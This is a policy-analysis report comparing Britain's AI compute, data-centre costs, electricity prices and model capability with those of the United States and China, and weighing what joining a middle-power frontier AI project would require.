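# The UK's AI capability compared with the US and China, and what joining a middle-power frontier AI project would require

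## What frontier AI requires and what counts as a middle power

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write, translate, program and answer scientific questions, whereas older AI software did a single job. A few companies in the United States and China do most advanced AI development, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy think tank, considers it unclear whether and on what terms the United Kingdom will have access to the results. Britain has strong universities, a government institute that tests AI models, and a leading laboratory in London, the American-owned Google DeepMind. Researchers have proposed that countries in this position, often called middle powers, pool their resources to build a frontier model together. Whether Britain could usefully join depends on what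 building such a model requires and how much of that Britain controls.

### Making a frontier model

An AI model of this kind is a very large network of simple processing units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights or parameters, which determine what the model does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the usual stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples and gradually learns patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

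Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can be based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code with verifiable answers, on an automatic check. Post-training needs less compute (computing power) than pre-training but a great deal of human labour, though developers increasingly replace some of that labour with synthetic data (examples generated by software).

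Inference is running the finished model to do work for users. Each answer used to take little compute. Newer "reasoning" models use more because they write out long intermediate steps before they reply. Much of the recent gain in capability has come from this extra computation and from post-training.

Before the final training run, which produces the named model, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research compute spending that goes on final runs. Their estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6% of about $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese developers, whose stock-market filings disclosed their research spending, the estimates were 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai) and 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax). Three companies are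 a small sample and the error bars are wide, but a quoted "cost of training" for a single model plainly leaves out most of what its developer spent.

A developer that follows the leaders should need less of this search because it can copy what worked. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share does not. One way to copy is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have improved models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation requires a stronger model to exist already, so it cannot directly advance the frontier.

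### The inputs, and how to count them

Analysts measure a training run by how many arithmetic operations it uses, called floating-point operations or FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 (a hundred million billion billion) operations in 2025, according to a summary of the safety report by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

Stocks of chips need a different unit, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. The H100-equivalent compares every chip with Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on peak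 speed on paper, so Nvidia's H800 would count as one full H100-equivalent despite having slower memory and slower links to other chips. Slow links are a handicap when thousands of chips have to work on one model.

Operations can be converted to chip-hours using Denain and Wu's assumptions. They take a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for a chip of this class (in 16-bit arithmetic) and assume that developers achieve 15–35% of it in pre-training. At 25%, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours, or 47 days on 100,000 chips. At their assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $170 million to $340 million. If that were a tenth of the research compute bill, as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole bill would be roughly $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion.

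Frontier AI requires a large supply of electricity as well as chips. OpenAI reported a compute fleet of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to supply about 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the same fleet at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. OpenAI owns very little of this hardware and rents most of it from cloud companies. For that reason, the number of chips a developer uses, the number it owns and the number in its home country are all different.

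Skilled researchers are harder to acquire in large numbers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of Meta, which had plenty of compute and data but appears to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. The memo describes data as a smaller obstacle, since most of what a developer needs is public and the expensive remainder is material that paid experts have labelled or written. Developers need money for all of these inputs, and spending has risen very fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

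AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have recently joined the list of requirements. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its human staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures show a leading developer turning compute into research labour on a large scale, though they measure running time and spending, not how much research the agents got done. A new project without a strong model of its own would have to buy that labour from the companies it hoped to catch up with, or use weaker agents.

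### Fixed and variable costs

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, while inference costs rise with use. Abecassis and colleagues base their economic case for pooling on this difference. They argue that each country would pay for its own inference anyway, but several countries can share the fixed cost of development.

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. The estimate is based on press reports of the company's projections near the end of that year. With half as many customers, Anthropic would have spent about half as much on inference but the same amount on training. Five countries splitting a training bill of that size equally would pay $820 million each, and six would pay about $680 million each.

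Fixed costs here are those that don't depend on the number of users. Members would pay them repeatedly, because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to repeat the whole process for every generation of models, with several training runs and many failed experiments each time. The line between fixed and variable costs is also less clear than it was, because reinforcement learning, synthetic data and research agents all use inference during development.

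Pooling also divides the cost of a model among its members but brings in no revenue. Commercial developers try to recover development costs from very large numbers of customers. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it split its compute about equally between research and inference. If a publicly funded model had few users, taxpayers in the member countries would have to cover the full fixed cost, however many countries joined. The economic argument therefore requires member countries to use the model as well as fund it.

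### Who counts as a middle power

International relations scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is, and writers on AI have adapted the term to suit their own questions. Three recent uses of the term all include the UK, for different reasons.

Abecassis and colleagues use the term "bridge powers" for countries that have significant talent, data and compute but lack the scale to sustain frontier development independently. A "frontier AI state" can develop and deploy frontier models and keep advancing them by its own means. Which group Britain belongs to depends on whether Google DeepMind's resources count as its own. DeepMind is a frontier developer, and Epoch AI estimates that it was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close behind OpenAI. But those chips are part of the fleet of its parent company, Google, and the British government has no claim on them.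 Without Google, Britain has the talent but not the scale, which fits the memo's description of a bridge power.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, defines middle powers more broadly, as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops and how governments regulate it. Its comparison table lists sixteen such countries and the European Union. They include Singapore and the UK, which stood third and fourth in the 2024 Global AI Index, a ranking of national AI capacity, and Vietnam, which stood 58th. The UK qualifies whether or not DeepMind is counted, because it cannot match American or Chinese spending. The category is too broad to be much help for a joint frontier project, because it includes both countries that could supply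 researchers and compute and countries that would mainly be customers.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that looks more exact. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction with no frontier developer, meaning that no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. It treats France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere build general-purpose models there but fall below that threshold. The sample includes Kenya, Nigeria and Peru as well as the UK.

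This test is hard to apply to Britain because Google has its headquarters in California and DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain passes if Google counts as the developer, but fails if DeepMind does, since it would then host one of the largest developers in the world. Schwab and colleagues chose the criterion because they study regulation, and they describe middle powers as states that must govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. That description fits Kenya better than Britain, where DeepMind's offices and many of its staff are subject to British law. The threshold of 10^26 operations is also rough. It measures the compute used in training, so it becomes a weaker guide to a model's capability as more of that capability comes from better methods and from compute at the time of use.

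The Oxford definition is the most useful of the three for a project that intends to build a model, because it is based on what a country can sustain alone. This report uses "middle power" in that sense from here on. Ministers have accepted the label for the UK. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, spoke in April 2026 of working with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada.

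### What "sovereign AI" can mean

Dozens of countries now have strategies for sovereign AI, which Chatham House defines as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. The term covers several goals, any one of which a country can achieve without the others: owning a model, hosting the computers, having assured access to someone else's model, and being able to change supplier.

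Owning a model means holding its weights, having the right to alter them, and being able to produce a successor. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, provide part of this. Nobody can recall a copy once it is on a British machine, but the licence may still restrict its use, and there is no guarantee of a next version. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, rules out most military applications. Singh and Sengupta (2025) observe in *Sovereign AI* that even a model that starts under national control can later acquire foreign dependencies through updates and connections to outside services.

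Hosting concerns where data centres are and who runs them. The UK government's AI action plan distinguishes compute that the state owns or allocates, compute that private firms own in the UK, and compute that foreign partners supply from abroad. Only the first gives the government direct control. As Chatham House notes, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities compel companies headquartered in the US to hand over data they store abroad. A server in Britain can therefore be subject to US orders. Even a domestically run cluster usually contains American chips. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and will therefore remain exposed to US jurisdiction, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

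Assured access means a country can count on using a foreign model when it needs to. A paid subscription does not provide this. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A British hospital or bank using either model could have lost the service even if it owned its own servers.

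Being able to switch suppliers limits the damage from such a loss. Switching requires software that runs on more than one model, data in portable formats and contracts that permit an exit. Such portability is central to what Brookings calls modular sovereignty, in which countries build their own capacity at some layers of the technology and manage their dependence at others. The Tony Blair Institute likewise advises governments to diversify where they cannot avoid relying on foreign suppliers. But switching from one American developer to another protects against a price rise or a company's failure, but not against a US government order that covers both. To protect against such an order, a country needs a supplier outside American jurisdiction, or an open-weight model that it has already downloaded and tested.

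These differences are easy to lose in a single score. Singh and Sengupta treat sovereignty as a continuum and write it as a weighted sum of four capacities:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

Here D stands for control of data, C for compute, M for models and N for the fit with national languages and values, and the weights reflect a government's priorities. A continuum makes sense because hardly any country has all of these or none. But a sum lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. A country could score well on data and compute even if all its important services ran on a model that a foreign government could switch off. Anyone who calls a project sovereign should therefore state which dependency it removes.

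Some dependencies would remain under any current plan. Chatham House concludes that full self-sufficiency in AI is impossible even for the United States and China, because the supply chains are too entangled. Abecassis and colleagues, who want middle powers to own a frontier model jointly, acknowledge that its computing power would in practice come from American-produced chips.

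## Computing power and the electricity to run it

Like other middle powers, Britain imports the chips it uses for AI. Chips from Nvidia, an American company, provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A country also needs sites for its chips and electricity to run them. China cannot get enough of the best chips, though it has ample electricity. Britain can buy the best chips but has relatively few, and its data centres wait longer for power than American ones.

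### National shares of AI compute

About 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. These estimates, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, come from a database of chip imports that the group launched in October 2026. The database uses customs records, which work well because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so chips bound for other countries pass through Taiwanese customs, as the Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains. The American share of new compute was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures.

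Epoch's summary gives separate shares only for the United States and China. Britain's share is part of the remaining 18%, along with Japan, the Gulf states, the European Union (EU) and everyone else. Other evidence suggests it is small. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the EU below 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future, puts Europe's current share at about 5%. In 2025, the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* put Britain alone at about 3% of the world's computing power, or 1.8 gigawatts (GW), but much of that capacity was unsuited to AI.

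A rough calculation from data-centre capacity gives a similar answer. The United States has about 22 times as much capacity as Britain, according to *Data Centres*, a November 2026 comparison by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. If AI chips made up the same proportion of capacity in both countries, Britain's share of the world's AI compute would be the US share of 72% divided by 22, or about 3%. The true figure is probably lower, because the very large sites built for AI training are mostly in the United States.

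Estimates of China's share vary widely because analysts count different things. One method is to add up the AI supercomputers that researchers can identify from public information. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this and attributed 75% of the performance in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China. The result depends heavily on which sites researchers can find. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. In April 2026 the website *UK public-sector AI compute* added up the sites in another Epoch dataset, which covers the largest data centres. The dataset then held only one Chinese site, which accounted for 3% of the combined American and Chinese total. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that Epoch was tracking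 more than 60 sites worldwide in July 2026, but that these represented only about 27% of deployed AI compute.

Analysts can also count chips by owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses chipmakers' sales to estimate how many chips Chinese companies have bought, but it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. That median would be roughly a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. The *AI Index* gives a world total of 17.1 million, so China would have about 12% of the world's compute with the smuggled chips and 8% without them. Its share would be about 9% under the lowest smuggling estimate and about 17% under the highest.

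*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 16% of the same world total. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models appear to need, gave nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

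Customs data avoid some of these problems, but smugglers can misstate where a shipment is going. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Estimates of China's share also depend on the unit used. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips were weaker models. Epoch's figure of about 10% is the most useful estimate for comparing countries because it uses the same method for all of them, but the true share could be several points higher because of smuggling.

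China is short of chips rather than electricity. It generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

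### Location, ownership and use

A country's rank in computing power depends on whether an analyst counts the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own or the chips its companies use.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Some of these companies' chips are in data centres outside the United States, so they count towards the host country's total by location but not by ownership. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* cites an Oxford University study which found that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres, and that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of those centres.

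Britain's position changes most when analysts count computing power by who uses it, rather than by who owns it or where it is. Google DeepMind was probably one of the two largest users of AI compute in the world at the end of 2025, so a ranking by users' headquarters could put London near the top. But the chips it uses are American-owned, and most of them are probably in the United States. China also does better by use than by location, because its companies can rent chips in other countries. American export controls generally allow this, with some restrictions on customers and purposes.

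Hosting foreign-owned chips still gives a government some influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that it can tax the data centre, inspect it and require it to keep certain data in the country. But the models that run there soon fall behind if the foreign provider stops updating them. A government that wants to train its own model needs chips it can assign to the job, which in Britain means the public supercomputers.

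### Public supercomputers

Britain's main public AI computers are Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Researchers and start-ups can apply to use them through the national AI Research Resource programme. *UK public-sector AI compute* lists Isambard-AI at about 21 AI-exaflops and Dawn at about one. An AI-exaflop is a billion billion low-precision operations per second. The government aims to reach 420 AI-exaflops by 2030 and had delivered about 5% of that by April 2026. *UK public-sector AI compute* also lists another 20 public facilities, including three being upgraded and two still being planned, but found no published AI-exaflops figure for any of them.

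These numbers are easier to judge in H100-equivalents. The website takes the H100's peak speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, so Isambard-AI comes to

21 × 10^18 ÷ 3.958 × 10^15 ≈ 5,300 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's peak figure and Isambard-AI's published speed both include the effect of sparsity, a technique that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the nominal speed, so the ratio is unaffected. Isambard-AI contains 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, close to the number calculated from the ratio.

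Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine, has about 0.3% of the capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, or one chip for every 320 of OpenAI's 1.7 million. Epoch's range for OpenAI puts the ratio between 1 to 240 and 1 to 410. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 47 days on 100,000 H100s at the efficiency assumed earlier. The same run would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about two years and five months, and by then the model would be far behind the frontier.

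The target of 420 AI-exaflops is modest by the same measure. It would give Britain about 106,000 H100-equivalents of public compute in 2030, close to the 103,000 that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

Computing power in the rest of the world will also have grown by 2030. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Five years at that rate would multiply quarterly sales almost a hundredfold. Growth may well slow, because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, as Epoch AI notes. Even if sales only doubled each year, they would grow 32-fold in five years, compared with the 19-fold increase in public capacity that the British target requires.

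The main new commitment is the £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, which ministers announced in June 2026. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, £750 million of this will pay for a national AI supercomputer due to start work in 2030. About £400 million of that is for chips, including £150 million that the government has promised in advance for new designs from start-ups and British firms. *Великобритания потратит $1 млрд на ИИ-суперкомпьютер с британскими чипами*, in the trade publication ServerNews, reports that the machine will go to the University of Edinburgh and succeed ARCHER2, the national supercomputer there. The government has not disclosed the new machine's speed.

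At the price per chip of Colossus, a supercomputer built by Elon Musk's company xAI, £400 million (about $536 million) would buy roughly 15,000 chips. Colossus had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which works out to $35,000 per chip, including the equipment around it. Britain needs about 100,000 more H100-equivalents to reach its target. For the Edinburgh machine to supply all of them, the cost of computing power would have to fall by a factor of six or seven before the government places its orders. Chips improve quickly, so a large fall is plausible, but the plan also reserves part of the money for new designs that may not perform as well as Nvidia's.

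The plan is more an industrial policy than an attempt to catch up in computing power. It puts £120 million into helping British companies design and test chips and £45 million into training and skills, while the state-owned British Business Bank will put up to £150 million into a fund for hardware companies. The government of Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer, has kept the commitment. In July its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that hardware gives a country more economic leverage than algorithms, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions*. He acknowledged that Britain has little chip manufacturing. A successful British chip designer would earn revenue and perhaps give Britain some bargaining power, but a foreign factory would probably still have to make the chips.

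Demand for public compute already exceeds what these machines can provide. When the government's Sovereign AI Fund offered computing time to start-ups, it received more than 200 applications for over 67 million chip-hours in three months, according to a TechRadar article. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even with no other users. The article's writer works for a company that sells computing power and has an interest in showing a shortage, and applicants tend to ask for more time than they need when it is free. Still, a joint frontier project that wanted to use Isambard-AI would have to displace researchers and companies that rely on it now.

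### Private data centres and the 2030 targets

Private companies own most of Britain's data-centre capacity. Figures from the trade association techUK imply a total of about 2 GW today, compared with about 44 GW in the United States, which has about five times as much per person. Most of the capacity in both countries runs cloud and business services rather than AI training. techUK expects Britain to add about 3 GW by 2030 and the United States about 76 GW.

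The government aims to have at least 6 GW of data-centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030. techUK forecasts that the country will have about 5 GW of all kinds by then, so it would miss the target even if every site could run AI chips. If UK data centres ran as many chips per gigawatt as OpenAI does, 6 GW would support more than 5 million H100-equivalents, about three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Private companies with their own customers would probably own most of these chips, so a joint project would have to rent them at market prices.

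Investment is well short of what 6 GW would need. In June 2026 the government celebrated pledges of £6 billion ($8.1 billion) for AI infrastructure, while the four largest American hyperscalers were expected to spend about $700 billion on capital investment that year, according to Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI*. Colossus's hardware cost $7 billion for 300 megawatts (MW). At that price, £6 billion would equip about 350 MW, or 6% of the target, leaving nothing for buildings or grid connections.

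Some of the projects that ministers had counted on have also stalled. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its planned infrastructure project. One reason it gave was that industrial energy cost four times as much in the UK as in Texas. The pause came two months before the government's £6 billion announcement, and it shows that pledged data centres may never be built. A company with sites in several countries can move its chips to wherever it can run them soonest and most cheaply.

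The government's main way of speeding up data centre construction is AI Growth Zones, designated areas where projects are supposed to get faster planning decisions and priority for grid connections. In June 2026 Hindustan Times described them as "little more than labels". That was a journalist's verdict rather than an audit of each zone, and large sites take years to build anywhere. But the zones are meant to save time, so slow progress is a more serious failing for them than for an ordinary building programme.

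### What delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out why companies put data centres in some countries and not others. It estimates the lifetime value of the same hypothetical 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries, including Britain. A site of that size is large but too small to train a frontier model today.

The model's construction costs cover the building, its electrical and cooling systems, any on-site power plant, and the chips, which are Nvidia GB200s. Running costs cover electricity, maintenance and staff. The model also accounts for each country's taxes and the time a project takes to open. Projected revenue is based on an assumed price of $10 per chip-hour, with the chips assumed to be busy 70% of the time. The model projects earnings over twelve years, adds an estimate of the business's value at the end, and discounts future income because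 money now is worth more than money later. The result for an American site is about $10 billion.

They then changed one input at a time and recorded how much of that value was lost.

| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opens 12 months later | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Site loses typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opens 3 months later | $178 million |
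| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |

A year's delay costs more than a doubling of the electricity price. A full site of this kind earns nearly $200 million a month, and a delay postpones all of that income, whereas electricity takes up less than 5% of revenue under the model's assumptions for the United States. The chips and servers cost far more than electricity. New Street Research, an investment research firm, estimates that they lose about seven times the annual electricity bill in value each year. They also cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference to the total. A company that develops its own models would also have less compute for research during the delay, a loss the table leaves out.

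The relevant measure is "time to power", the time from a project's approval to the day its first chips start working. The estimated time is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. American companies can be much faster than the average. OpenAI had the first 147 MW of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months.

Britain's ten extra months would cost about $480 million, or roughly 5% of the site's value, based on interpolation between the paper's results for six and twelve months.

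Electricity prices could reduce the value of a British site even more than delay. In the model, a 50% increase in the electricity price causes a loss of $221 million, and the loss rises in proportion to the increase, reaching $441 million at 100%. If British electricity cost four times as much as American electricity, as in OpenAI's comparison with Texas, the increase would be 300% and the loss about $1.3 billion, or 13% of the site's value. Delay would add 5%, bringing the total to about 18%. The true figure could be lower, because electricity is cheaper in Texas than in much of the United States, or higher, because British sites also miss out on the tax incentives that American states offer. If the British price were three times the American one, the loss from electricity would be about 9%.

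In either case, electricity prices cost a British site more than delay does. This is consistent with the paper's main finding, which compares a year's delay with a doubling of the price, because British prices are much more than double American ones. If the Growth Zones cut the British time to power to the American level but left prices alone, they would recover only about 5% of the site's value.

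The paper presents its specific figures as tentative because most of the industry's contracts are private and it had to rely mainly on public data. It treats the broad patterns as more reliable than any one number. Demand matters more than any of the differences between countries. A 5% increase in revenue would raise the value of an American site by about 8.5%. The American advantage could shrink, since another year of delay would move the United States from second place to fifth among the ten countries, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada.

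A joint frontier project would not be trying to maximise profit, so the dollar values apply to it only indirectly, but delay would still hurt it. At the recent rate of growth, the computing power sold worldwide each quarter more than doubles in ten months, so a project that opened ten months late would face much better-equipped competitors. Its members could also build outside Britain, since pooling resources doesn't require the chips to be there. Canada and Finland have cheaper power, and their cool climates reduce the cost of cooling.

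### Electricity prices, grid connections and planning

High electricity prices affect a data centre for as long as it runs. The model uses an all-in American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a price four times as high would be 30 cents. A site drawing 100 MW around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $66 million at the American price and $263 million at the higher one. Commercial operators whose capacity is fully booked can absorb the extra $197 million a year, since the same site earns more than $2 billion. If a publicly funded project had few paying customers, taxpayers would pay the higher bill.

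Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to shorten the wait for power rather than subsidise electricity for data centres, arguing that the industry is already lucrative and public money is scarce. That advice makes sense for a country with average electricity prices. It is less convincing for Britain, where prices are high enough that a company could get a prompt connection and still prefer Texas. But subsidising a single 100 MW site to bring its price down from 30 cents per kWh to the American level would cost $197 million a year, and the 6 GW target would require sixty such sites.

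Most of the delay comes from the electricity grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, using figures from the International Energy Agency and local reports, put the wait to connect a new data centre at five to seven years in Britain, one to three in the United States as a whole, up to seven in both Germany and northern Virginia, and up to ten in the Netherlands. Within Britain, the wait is roughly three years in Scotland and can be five or more elsewhere, which favours building in Scotland even though most of the customers are further south.

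These waits are longer than the model's 34 months because that figure averages two cases, one in which the site waits for the grid and one in which it starts with its own gas turbines and connects later. On-site generation, or "behind-the-meter" power, can bring the opening forward by a year or more, and many American developers now use it. But the electricity usually costs more than grid power, the turbines pollute, and large ones now take two to three years or longer to arrive. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. A British project that could not get turbines, or permission to run them, would face the full wait for the grid.

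The queue grew partly because the grid operator for years offered places in the order in which developers applied, so speculative projects could hold up others that were ready to build. Power companies sometimes waited ten years or more to connect new generation. Under reforms that the energy regulator approved in 2025, projects must show that they are ready, for example by securing rights to their land, before they get a firm place. This should remove many projects that were never likely to be built, but it does not add capacity, so sites in areas where the grid is congested will still have to wait for new power lines and transformers.

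Planning permission adds to this time, because the model's timeline starts only once a project has its main permits. In England a developer normally applies to the local council, although ministers can take over the decision on a large scheme. Growth Zones are meant to shorten this stage, but in July 2026 Narayan was still calling for faster planning approval for infrastructure. The Carnegie paper suggests that the state review a project quickly if the developer uses clean energy, pays for grid improvements or makes commitments on tax. This would cost the Treasury little and could give the government some say over what gets built. It would work only if officials can decide faster, and companies that watched Stargate UK stall may want to see that happen before they commit their chips.

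## AI models and companies in the UK, and who controls them

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best Chinese models, such as the Kimi K3 series from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, are about six months behind. No British-controlled company has released a general-purpose model close to either group in capability. How Britain ranks depends on whether Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, counts as British.

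### How far China is behind

Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months, by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. They often use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests). The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

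Measurements from 2026 fall on both sides of that average. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have been four months behind closed models since January. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. American government testers judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model nearly matched the leaders in mathematics but did worse in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

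Kimi K3 also ranks differently from one test to another. It topped a public coding leaderboard within hours of its July release, but a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the overall gap at six and a half months.

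The Next Web (2026) reported a much smaller gap, with the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart in March. That figure comes from Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and a ByteDance model scored 1,464. On this kind of rating scale, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Users' preferences are also a weak guide to how models handle very hard problems.

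Even the better estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones are only accurate to within a month or two. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends fitting smooth curves to both countries' results and measuring the distance between them. Comparing release dates also understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the gap for this reason.

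### How distillation narrows the gap

On compute alone, China should be further behind than it is. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead to about 6.5 months.

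These figures also give a rough exchange rate between compute and time. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth

13 months ÷ 4 = 3.25 months.

Distillation therefore helps Chinese developers as much as two doublings of compute, or four times as many chips. Many national projects would have roughly a hundredth of the leaders' compute. By the same rule, they would be about 22 months behind without distillation, though the rule may not hold that far outside the range it came from.

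Distillation, which trains one model to copy another's answers and can also copy its visible reasoning, saves the most effort when the original training was expensive. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company using distillation can imitate the successful results without paying for the failed attempts. In one experiment, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

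Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's skills into its own model, other developers can distil from that one.

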